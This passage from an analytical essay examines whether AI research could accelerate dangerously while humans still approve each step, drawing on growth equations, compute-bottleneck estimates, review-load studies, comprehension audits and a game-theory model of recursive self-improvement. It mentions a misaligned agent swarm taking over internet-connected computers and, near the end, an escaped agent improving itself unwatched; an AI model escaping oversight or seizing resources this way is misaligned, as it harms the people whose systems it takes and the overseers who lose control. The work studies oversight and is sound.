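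Some signatories put their reasons more strongly. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expected new models every couple of weeks that would significantly increase the consequences of misuse, and worried that efforts to reduce the risks would not keep up. His colleague Leo Gao compared the point at which AI builds better AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Daniel Eth, who writes on AI safety, offers a milder reading in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, on thezvi. He compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not fitting the car with a rocket engine that you can't turn off.

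OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. On the day it appeared, only about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff had signed, by an informal count. The letter shows that leaders at the top AI companies fear speed, but not that most of their employees do.

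OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of slowing AI development to give "enough time for society to harden" around new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Then, in September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and AI's "drastically faster" progress since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

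Amodei's second reason involves both autonomy and speed. The attack was a failure of human direction, but he sets a deadline because he assumes that agents will become more capable before people learn to align them.

The evidence for a sudden acceleration since the summer is mixed. Epoch AI's index shows no recent jump, though it might be too imprecise to show one. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. That supports Amodei's view of the cause, but AI could account for half of a company's progress without the overall pace having suddenly increased.

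Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called the direction of Amodei's essay "correct for meeting this critical moment", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. But when Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI earlier in the year, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down, and that he thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Amodei's motives matter for predicting what Anthropic will do, but much less for judging whether speed is dangerous.

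### Would speed not bring defences sooner too?

AI that can find software flaws five times as fast may also repair them five times as fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI systems to be among the best defences against other AI that is carelessly built or maliciously used. Chan and colleagues add that rapid progress could push governments into reforms they would otherwise postpone.

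How much this helps depends on which parts of the defence speed up. Suppose the six-month defence takes four months of research and two months of installation, and AI progress becomes five times as fast.

| What speeds up | Time to defence | Lag at 75 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months | 37.5 points |
| Research, five times as fast | 2.8 months | 17.5 points |
| Research, which now takes no time | 2 months | 12.5 points |

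Even if research took no time, the lag would be longer than the 7.5 points at today's pace. To keep it from growing, defenders would have to finish the whole job five times as fast. That might be possible for a software fix that computers install automatically, but it is much harder to imagine for a new law, a vaccine factory or an international inspection system. The objection is therefore strong in computer security but weak in most other areas.

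Speed also has benefits beyond defence. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease only a few years before there was a cure. People who want to slow AI should accept that some patients may die waiting for cures that would otherwise have come in time. But slowing AI would probably delay cures by less than it delays AI, because a new drug must still go through trials in human patients. If better AI saves a year of laboratory work and the trials take as long as before, slowing AI for a year delays cures by a year at most, and by much less if the trials are already the bottleneck.

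These arguments don't prove that faster progress is worse overall. Forethought explicitly does not claim that it is, and Chan and colleagues leave the question open. But the arguments do show that the balance of benefits and harms depends on whether defences and institutions can keep up, and a rule that only requires human approval of the research does not ensure that they can.

### Is the level reached the real danger?

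Advocates of a ban on superintelligence instead see the danger in building AI that people can't control, and think it makes little difference whether a company gets there in one year or ten. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, writes in the online magazine Persuasion that there is no technical solution in sight for controlling AI vastly more capable than people, and he wants an international prohibition. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman with a bill to that effect, as saying, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control."

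Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to the employees' letter on similar grounds. The signatories want to buy time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but Soares doubted that either would do much to restrain a superintelligence that could improve itself. If he is right, slow, approved self-improvement leads to the same disaster as fast self-improvement.

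The reply is that time helps if people use it to solve the problem. Suppose the first dangerous level of capability is 30 points above today's best model. At 15 points a year, companies would reach it in two years, and at 75 points a year in about five months. If people needed 18 months to learn how to control such a system, only the slower pace would give them enough time. If they needed ten years, both paces would be too fast, and if control were impossible, any pace would be.

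Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He also wants time for testing and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He sees no similar case for the pause that others proposed in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of capable agents.

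In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small, even with AI speeding up the safety research. In the example, allowing ten years of preparation would mean limiting progress to 3 points a year, a fifth of the current pace. Companies would probably see a limit that strict as little different from a ban. The two camps therefore disagree more about how long it will take to achieve control than about whether speed matters, and nobody has shown that a year or two would be enough.

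Companies can use some of the time gained by slowing down. In November, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, moved staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This work was useful, but the delay gave people outside the company almost no extra time. Lifland's modelling suggests that it pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

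Miotti's proposal also gives a reason not to rely on slow progress alone. He argues that governments could enforce a ban today because building the most capable AI takes scarce chips and data centres that are visible to satellites. Within a few years, better algorithms and hardware might let much smaller groups build it undetected. If so, a decade of slow, approved progress could leave governments less able to prevent superintelligence than they are now, unless they used part of that decade to agree on how to stop it.

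## How fast could AI research go while people approve each step?

A company whose managers approve every new model could still speed up its research a great deal, because approval takes little of the schedule and AI agents may do more and more of the remaining work. Its speed would depend mainly on how much each model speeds up work on the next and how long the managers take to decide.

### The feedback loop

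In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research produces new technology. Applied to AI, it is

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*<sup>1−β</sup> · *R*<sup>λ</sup>.

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, meaning how much a company can get out of a given amount of computing power. *R* is research effort, and *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 50% faster. The exponent β accounts for good ideas becoming harder to find. The larger β is, the more effort each further doubling of quality takes.

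While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out what changes when AI takes over. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers, so *R* = *C* · *A*, where *C* is the computing power devoted to research. The equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *C*<sup>λ</sup> · *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>.

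If *C* stays fixed, each doubling of quality takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before. After one doubling, quality rises 2<sup>1+λ−β</sup> times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as large an increase, so it takes 2 / 2<sup>1+λ−β</sup> = 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long.

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if λ is smaller. A modest difference in β is enough to change the result, as the table shows for λ = 0.6 and a first doubling time of six months.

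| β | First doubling | Second | Third | Eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 months | 5.6 months | 5.2 months | 3.0 months |
| 0.75 | 6.0 months | 6.7 months | 7.4 months | 17.0 months |

With β = 0.5, the doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to about seven and a half years. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field believes AI will become infinitely good, and he expects something to break the pattern first. He also notes that *A* measures efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour more than in intelligence. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter.

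The equation has no term for approval. A company whose managers approve every model has the same λ and β as one whose managers approve none, and its software improves just as fast unless approval takes time.

### How much human review slows things down

Suppose a company now takes 52 weeks to develop a new generation of models, including two weeks for people to review the evidence and decide whether to go ahead. If AI does the other 50 weeks' work 20 times as fast, that work takes 2.5 weeks and the whole generation takes 4.5. The company then develops models 11.6 times as fast as before, with people still approving every step. Even if the research took no time, the two-week review would limit the company to 26 times its original speed.

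A longer review lowers both figures.

| Review in each generation | Time per generation | Speed compared with today | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3.5 weeks | 14.9 times | 52 times |
| 2 weeks | 4.5 weeks | 11.6 times | 26 times |
| 4 weeks | 6.5 weeks | 8.0 times | 13 times |
| 8 weeks | 10.5 weeks | 5.0 times | 6.5 times |
| 26 weeks | 28.5 weeks | 1.8 times | 2 times |

Four two-week reviews delay research as much as one eight-week review if research stops for each one. A rule that a person must approve every experiment could slow research much more. If a generation required 250 experiments and each decision took half a working day, one reviewer would need 25 weeks. Ten reviewers working in parallel would need only two and a half weeks, so the company could recover most of the lost time by hiring more reviewers.

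Even if reviewers rejected half of all generations and the agents had to start each of those again from scratch, the company would still be going nearly six times as fast as today. The average time per approved generation would rise from 4.5 weeks to nine. If reviewers rejected one in four, it would rise to six weeks.

However, at 4.5 weeks per generation, reviewers would spend about 23 weeks a year on reviews, up from two now. Chan and colleagues add that automated researchers produce more experiments, code and decisions to check each week. They also think AI tools might do some of the checking better or more cheaply than people. If such tools cut the review from two weeks to two working days, a generation would take 2.9 weeks and the ceiling would rise to 130 times today's pace.

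A company could also let its agents start building the next model while people were still reviewing the last one. A new model could then arrive every 2.5 weeks, but people would be approving work that the agents had already built on. A ban that required approval in advance would forbid this. The company could still speed up reviews by hiring more people or giving them better tools, though hurried reviews might not catch much.

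Ord calls the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. He shows that if it can't fall below some minimum, AI can't become infinitely capable in a finite time, however much each generation improves on the last. A compulsory two-week review would set such a minimum.

But progress could still be extremely fast. Ord describes a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which computing speed first doubles in two years, then in one, then in six months, and so on, becoming infinite after four years. If people spent two weeks reviewing each doubling, the first ten doublings would take about 4.4 years instead of 4.0. After that, speed would keep doubling roughly every two weeks. Ord says real chip factories couldn't keep up with this. They would therefore limit growth before the reviews did. He also points out that AI research could be dangerous without runaway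 growth. If automation made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Does the loop sustain itself?

AI already contributes to AI research, so economists ask whether this feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this self-sustaining acceleration. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback and others only to full automation.

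In their model, acceleration sustains itself when the product of three numbers is greater than 1. The first is the return to research (λ/β in the notation above), which measures how much software improves when research effort grows. The second measures how much AI capabilities improve when software improves, and the third measures how much research effort grows when AI capabilities improve.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithms became roughly three times as efficient each year while research inputs also roughly tripled. They also find that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's capabilities index. On these figures, the loop would sustain itself if each extra point made research at least 15 per cent more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have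 to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 4<sup>1/16</sup> = 1.09, or 9 per cent a point. To reach the threshold, their productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

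This is less reassuring about the next two years than about the past two, because the 9 per cent is an average and the gains are probably growing. If productivity went from twice to four times its original level during the last five of those 16 points, the recent gain was about 15 per cent a point, which is at the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. Another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts the growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If only that figure changes in their formula, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is really growing ninefold a year, the threshold rises to about 31 per cent. In a note for METR, two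 of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by a different route. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

*R*<sub>AI</sub> = χ*a* / σ.

Here *a* is how much a small advance in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and training, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If *a*χ/σ is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. Suppose an advance could raise productivity by 3 per cent and further progress becomes 1.5 per cent harder. If 60 per cent of the gain survives, the ratio is 1.2 and the improvements grow. If only 40 per cent survives, the ratio is 0.8 and they die away.

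Reviewers who reject many of the agents' results lower χ, and could stop the loop from amplifying itself. If they instead approve nearly everything after two weeks, the improvements still build on one another, but each cycle takes longer. Burtsev notes that a company can keep many people involved and still pass on most of the gain if they assess the AI's work efficiently. A highly autonomous system might pass on little because its work keeps failing the tests.

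Companies can also amplify one another's progress. Suppose there are two companies, and each advance at one leads, in the next cycle, to an advance 0.7 times as large at the same company and one 0.4 times as large at its rival. Neither company's progress would sustain itself alone, because 0.7 is less than 1. But the two effects add up to 1.1, so progress across the industry does sustain itself. Managers who examined only their own company's research would see no sign of this.

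A self-sustaining loop may not last, because ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the work it is good at and then gets stuck on the rest. For example, if training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI makes one 100 times as efficient, the total cost falls by only about half. Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

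Some evidence suggests that AI agents still make mainly the easier improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare them to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, and METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1 per cent. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version from March 2026, which people had already optimised heavily with only small contributions from agents. But optimising one small program is a narrow test, and it shows little about how quickly agents will learn to find harder improvements.

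### The argument over computing power

Automated researchers would need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 to train the models it released and the rest to run experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

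How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe this kind of substitution with a number, ρ. The more negative ρ is, the less one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

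The formula behind this result shows how sensitive it is. If researchers and computing power have equal weight, progress is proportional to

(½*L*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*E*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>,

where *L* is research labour and *E* is computing power for experiments, each measured relative to today. When ρ is negative and *L* grows without limit, the labour term shrinks to nothing and the greatest possible speedup is 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup>.

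| ρ | Greatest speedup with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | About 1,000 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −1 | 2 times |

Nobody knows yet which row is right. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out by studying how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. Epoch AI, as quoted by Forethought, also knows of no good estimate for AI research.

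People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 report for Forethought, argue that training runs and experiments could keep getting faster as algorithms improve. Ord accepts that this could work for a while, but expects training times to reach a minimum eventually.

Some new algorithms, however, seem to help mainly when companies use them to train very large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found algorithmic progress of about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If so, automated researchers might discover good algorithms that their company lacks the chips to use.

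Companies can buy more chips, and better AI brings in revenue to pay for them. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. But new data centres take time to build, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

The compute argument is a good reason to doubt that AI progress will accelerate without limit, but a weaker reason to think people could keep up. A 30-fold speedup would fit a year of progress into about 12 days, which is faster than the 26-fold ceiling that a two-week review would impose. A shortage of chips would keep approved research near today's pace only if ρ is strongly negative.

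### What people have measured so far

No existing measure shows directly how much AI has sped up AI research. The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete about half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It has grown exponentially or perhaps faster, but Ord warns against using it to detect an intelligence explosion. He compares the horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. A system with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's test with perfect reliability, but it might still be unable to learn on the job or come up with original ideas.

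Epoch's index has a different limitation, because a straight line on one scale can be a steep curve on another. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in their ratings but exponentially in their odds of beating a given opponent. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as the exponential of the index, so the recent gain of 14 to 15 points a year is exponential growth on their scale. Only a rising number of points each year would suggest that the loop was adding speed, and even that could have another cause. Burtsev points out more generally that large budgets can produce fast progress without a self-amplifying loop, and that a loop that has just become self-amplifying may be too slow to notice.

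Surveys and company records show the research itself more directly, but their results depend on what they count. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a METR survey, technical workers put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported. People may overestimate their own gains, and more code does not always mean more progress.

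These figures could all be consistent with a much smaller increase in the overall pace. If AI made two-thirds of the work four times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would be only twice as fast, which is close to the nearly twofold speedup that METR found at Anthropic in November. Amodei believes progress has quickened since the summer, but a twofold speedup is still far from the 11.6-fold one in the example above. At twice today's pace, a two-week review would take only 8 per cent of each generation, so people could approve every model without slowing the work much.

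AI also seems to be getting better at deciding what research to do. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 did better than the people about half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time. Choosing the right experiment saves computing power, which automated researchers might run short of.

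Forecasts still differ widely, and they are not all about the same thing. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that by 2029 the effective computing power behind AI would be growing three times as fast as before, and highly accurate forecasters known as superforecasters gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Such a system might build its successor no faster than people would.

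### The 22-author paper

On 28 September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 20 co-authors, including scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. Clark, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz were among the co-authors and signed in a personal capacity.

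They argue that the research workforce could suddenly grow much larger. Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI, but a company can run many copies of a model at once, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Automation appears to be under way, based on the companies' own figures. Anthropic reports that AI did 26 per cent of its research in August under only high-level supervision.

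Dong Jing's Chinese account, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, gives the main calculation from Hinton's first paper on recursive self-improvement. Studies of three areas of AI research put the return to research between about 1.2 and 1.9. If companies fully automated AI research and returns stayed similar, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so that what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

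This may be compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop does not yet sustain itself. They estimated the effect of AI that helps human researchers, whereas the 22 authors described AI that has replaced them. Once software efficiency feeds fully into research effort, the loop accelerates if the return to research is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate is 1, so the loop would then accelerate if the true figure were even slightly higher.

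Under the growth equation, with λ = 0.6 and a return of 1.9, progress becomes ten times as fast in 18 months only if software quality is already doubling every 3.6 months at the start. With a return of 1.2, it must be doubling every 1.3 months. Efficiency that triples each year doubles only about every 7.6 months, and even efficiency that grows tenfold each year doubles about every 3.6 months. The forecast therefore requires a very fast start, which a thousandfold increase in the number of researchers might provide. With λ = 0.6 and no shortage of chips, such an increase would immediately make progress about 63 times as fast.

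A shortage of chips could change the answer. If labour and computing power for experiments each account for half of research effort, doubling the number of automated researchers would raise that effort by only about 41 per cent. Even a return of 1.9 would then count for only 0.95, just short of the threshold, unless better software also reduced the computing power that experiments need, as Eth and Davidson expect. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the 22 authors acknowledge that limits on hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. They still think the preliminary evidence suggests that the loop could overcome such obstacles.

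If they are right, people could still approve every generation. A company could make a year's progress at today's pace in 5.2 weeks, including two weeks of human review, if its agents did the remaining work about 16 times as fast as today. To guarantee that the pace stayed below ten times today's, a government would have to require more than 5.2 weeks of review for each generation that made a year's progress, and ban work on the next generation until the review ended.

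## Can the dangers of autonomy and speed be separated?

Autonomy and speed can reinforce each other. Taking people out of research removes its slowest step, and faster research leaves the remaining people less time to follow it. A company that developed models ten times as fast as today could still have people approve each one, but those people might not understand what they were approving. Clymer and colleagues call the risks of automation and the risks of rapid improvement "interrelated", although they set a separate threshold for each.

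### How people lose track

If an agent asks for permission every few minutes, its user may soon stop reading the requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this "approval fatigue" as one of several ways people get worse at overseeing agents. Agents also produce plans, code and reports faster than anyone can review them, so people take shortcuts. Experienced developers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

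People also lose skills they don't use. In 1983, Bainbridge described an irony of automation that Mitchell and colleagues apply to AI agents. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to step in when it matters most.

Overwork and lost skill need different remedies. If reviewers have too much to read, a company can slow down or hire more of them. A slower pace helps reviewers who have lost the skill to judge the work only if they spend the extra time doing research themselves. Autonomy could therefore weaken oversight even at a company that develops AI slowly.

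### Testing whether people understand

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that oversight becomes empty once people's understanding falls below a certain level. A person above that level can check more than whether an answer sounds plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call for help. A person below it can still approve or refuse but has no sound basis for either. Lin and colleagues expect oversight to fail suddenly, because on ordinary days the AI makes up for what its user doesn't know.

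*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a way to test for this at AI companies. Independent auditors with access to a company's code and records would pick a piece of research, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. After studying it, they would call in the people responsible for it, at short notice, for a meeting much like an oral exam, lasting perhaps 90 minutes.

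The staff would have to explain, without AI's help, how they designed the work, how it behaves and fails, and why they made the main decisions. At least one of them would have to be able to explain each important point. Nobody would have to explain what goes on inside the model, because the whole field lacks that understanding. If the staff failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work, including internal use, until they could show they understood it. After repeated failures, the unit responsible would lose its authority to release anything.

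The auditors would examine only a sample, but their chance of finding at least one failure grows with each random audit, just as the risk of an inherited fault grows with each generation. If staff don't understand 25 per cent of their work, the auditors would need 17 audits to have a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure. They would need 90 if staff don't understand 5 per cent.

These numbers don't depend on how much research the company does, so 17 audits a quarter would be just as likely to expose the problem at a company working five times as fast. But in that quarter the company would make as much progress as it now makes in 15 months. To find the problem after only three months' worth of progress at today's pace, the auditors would have to complete all 17 audits in less than three weeks.

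The evidence for a threshold is thin. Lin and colleagues illustrate it with a conceptual diagram, not measurements, and Bodkin and colleagues take the idea from them. The evidence that relying on AI reduces understanding is better. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, who found that developers learning a new programming library with AI became worse at reading code, fixing bugs and grasping the concepts, and were not significantly faster on average. However, Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, cautions that nobody can yet tell whether AI erodes skills across the population, because usage records don't show what people could do without it. Even a proven decline would not show that oversight collapses at a threshold rather than worsening gradually.

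Bodkin and colleagues also measured how closely people review code in the open-source projects of 224 organisations. From early 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of their earlier level for code with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for other code. Meanwhile, the typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code. People seem to have written about as many comments as before but spread them over far more code.

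An audit could be useful even without a natural threshold. A driving test needs a pass mark, although drivers don't suddenly become safe when they reach it. The bigger problem is that no leading AI company has tried such an audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting setup. They concede that if everyone passed, the pilot could not show whether the staff understood their work or the test was too easy.

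### One company's code reviews

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to human review at a software company whose output grew quickly. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally checks before accepting. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

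By the end, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
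| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share that an automated tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. On these figures, the number of pull requests that finished the process without a reviewer's comment roughly quadrupled.

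As the company produced more code, each change got less human attention, and letting some work bypass human reviewers helped the company keep up its pace. It could have avoided this by having about 3.1 times as many reviewers as before. The dangers of speed and autonomy were therefore linked by the cost of review, and a company willing to pay for more review could have weakened that link.

Code quality did not obviously drop when people reviewed changes less thoroughly. The share of pull requests that the company accepted stayed roughly flat, as did the share that undid earlier changes. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the mistakes that people missed. He and his colleagues see these results as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but warn that the measures miss many defects and don't show whether code is becoming harder to maintain. The acceptance rate is also a weaker measure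 of quality once reviewers become more lenient.

Reviewers can evidently give AI-written code careful attention. At this company, pull requests written by AI drew about 9 per cent more human comments than comparable ones after the target was set. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) similarly found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than those from people. But in the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Reviewers may not have enough attention for everything that AI writes.

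The study is much weaker evidence about frontier AI research. The company sells customer-support software, where a user may quickly notice a fault and an engineer can undo the change. A fault in training data might not appear until a new model had learned from it, and correcting the data would not fix that model. The study didn't test whether reviewers could catch deliberate sabotage, and it covers only one company, whose developers chose when to start using AI. The study gives good reason to expect approval to become more superficial when reviewers have more to review, but little reason to think this would be safe when the product is a more capable AI.

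### When an informed person approves anyway

Someone who understood the research perfectly might still approve a dangerous step because a rival was about to take it. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) models this as a game in which two companies or countries, A and B, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage *r* to both players. If the damage from two projects adds up, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

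| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − 2*r*, 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r*, −*r* |
| A holds back | −*r*, 1 − *r* | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 − *r* by starting, so both players start whenever *r* is less than 1. But then each receives 1 − 2*r*, which is negative if *r* is more than ½. When *r* is between ½ and 1, the players are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each has a reason to start, yet both would be better off if neither did.

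Conitzer works through three values of *r*, then repeats the last on the assumption that a second project adds no further damage.

| Expected damage *r* | Both start | Only one starts | Neither starts | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | ½ each | ¾ for the starter, −¼ for the other | 0 each | Both start and both gain |
| ¾ | −½ each | ¼ for the starter, −¾ for the other | 0 each | Both start and both lose |
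| 3/2 | −2 each | −½ for the starter, −3/2 for the other | 0 each | Neither starts |
| 3/2, with no extra damage from a second project | −½ each | −½ for the starter, −3/2 for the other | 0 each | Both start or neither does |

The last row could apply if self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. Conitzer compares this case to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived alone, but if one does, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark, because the whole house will burn down anyway if it really is that flammable. He thinks the truth about self-improvement is probably somewhere between the two assumptions about damage.

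An informed person may therefore approve a step that both sides would rather avoid. With *r* at ¾, a chief executive who knew every number in the table would still approve the step, so a comprehension audit would find nothing wrong. Requiring human approval does not change the payoffs if each side appoints its own approver.

An agreement between the two sides could change the outcome, but how much enforcement it needs depends on the game. When *r* is ¾, a side that secretly broke the agreement would gain ¼, so the agreement would need penalties. In the flammable house, a side that broke it would lose ½, so each side would mainly need to know that the other was holding back.

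Speed could make approval still more tempting. Conitzer's payoffs don't include a penalty for falling behind. Suppose a player loses a further 1 if it holds back while its rival starts. In the third row of the table, it would then get −5/2, which is worse than the −2 it would get by starting too. Two players who both had good reason to hold back might now start because each expected the other to. Faster self-improvement is likely to make the penalty larger, because a player could fall further behind by waiting.

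These numbers are only illustrations. Conitzer doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to know *r*, and real companies may drift into self-improvement without making a single clear decision. Uncertainty about *r* is also a problem for approval, because a manager who believes that *r* is ¼ will see no reason to refuse.

### Slow without people, fast with them

Autonomy and speed don't always go together. As an ordinary user, Conitzer gave an AI system one general instruction, to train the largest language model it could with the computing power it had, and it trained a small model from scratch. When he asked for improvements, it tried and tested several, apparently with some success. The system did nearly all the work without direction, but the model it made was far less capable than the system itself.

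A system that improves slowly can still become dangerous if nobody is watching. Suppose an agent escaped and improved by 3 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a fifth of the current pace of the best models. A limit on speed would never apply to it. In ten years it would gain 30 points, more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Nobody would have checked whether its goals had changed.

People can also produce a sudden leap without automating their research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points. By that estimate, if human researchers found a training method that needed only a tenth of the computing power, it would add about 15 points, or about a year's progress, in one step. Ten times as many chips should have a similar effect.

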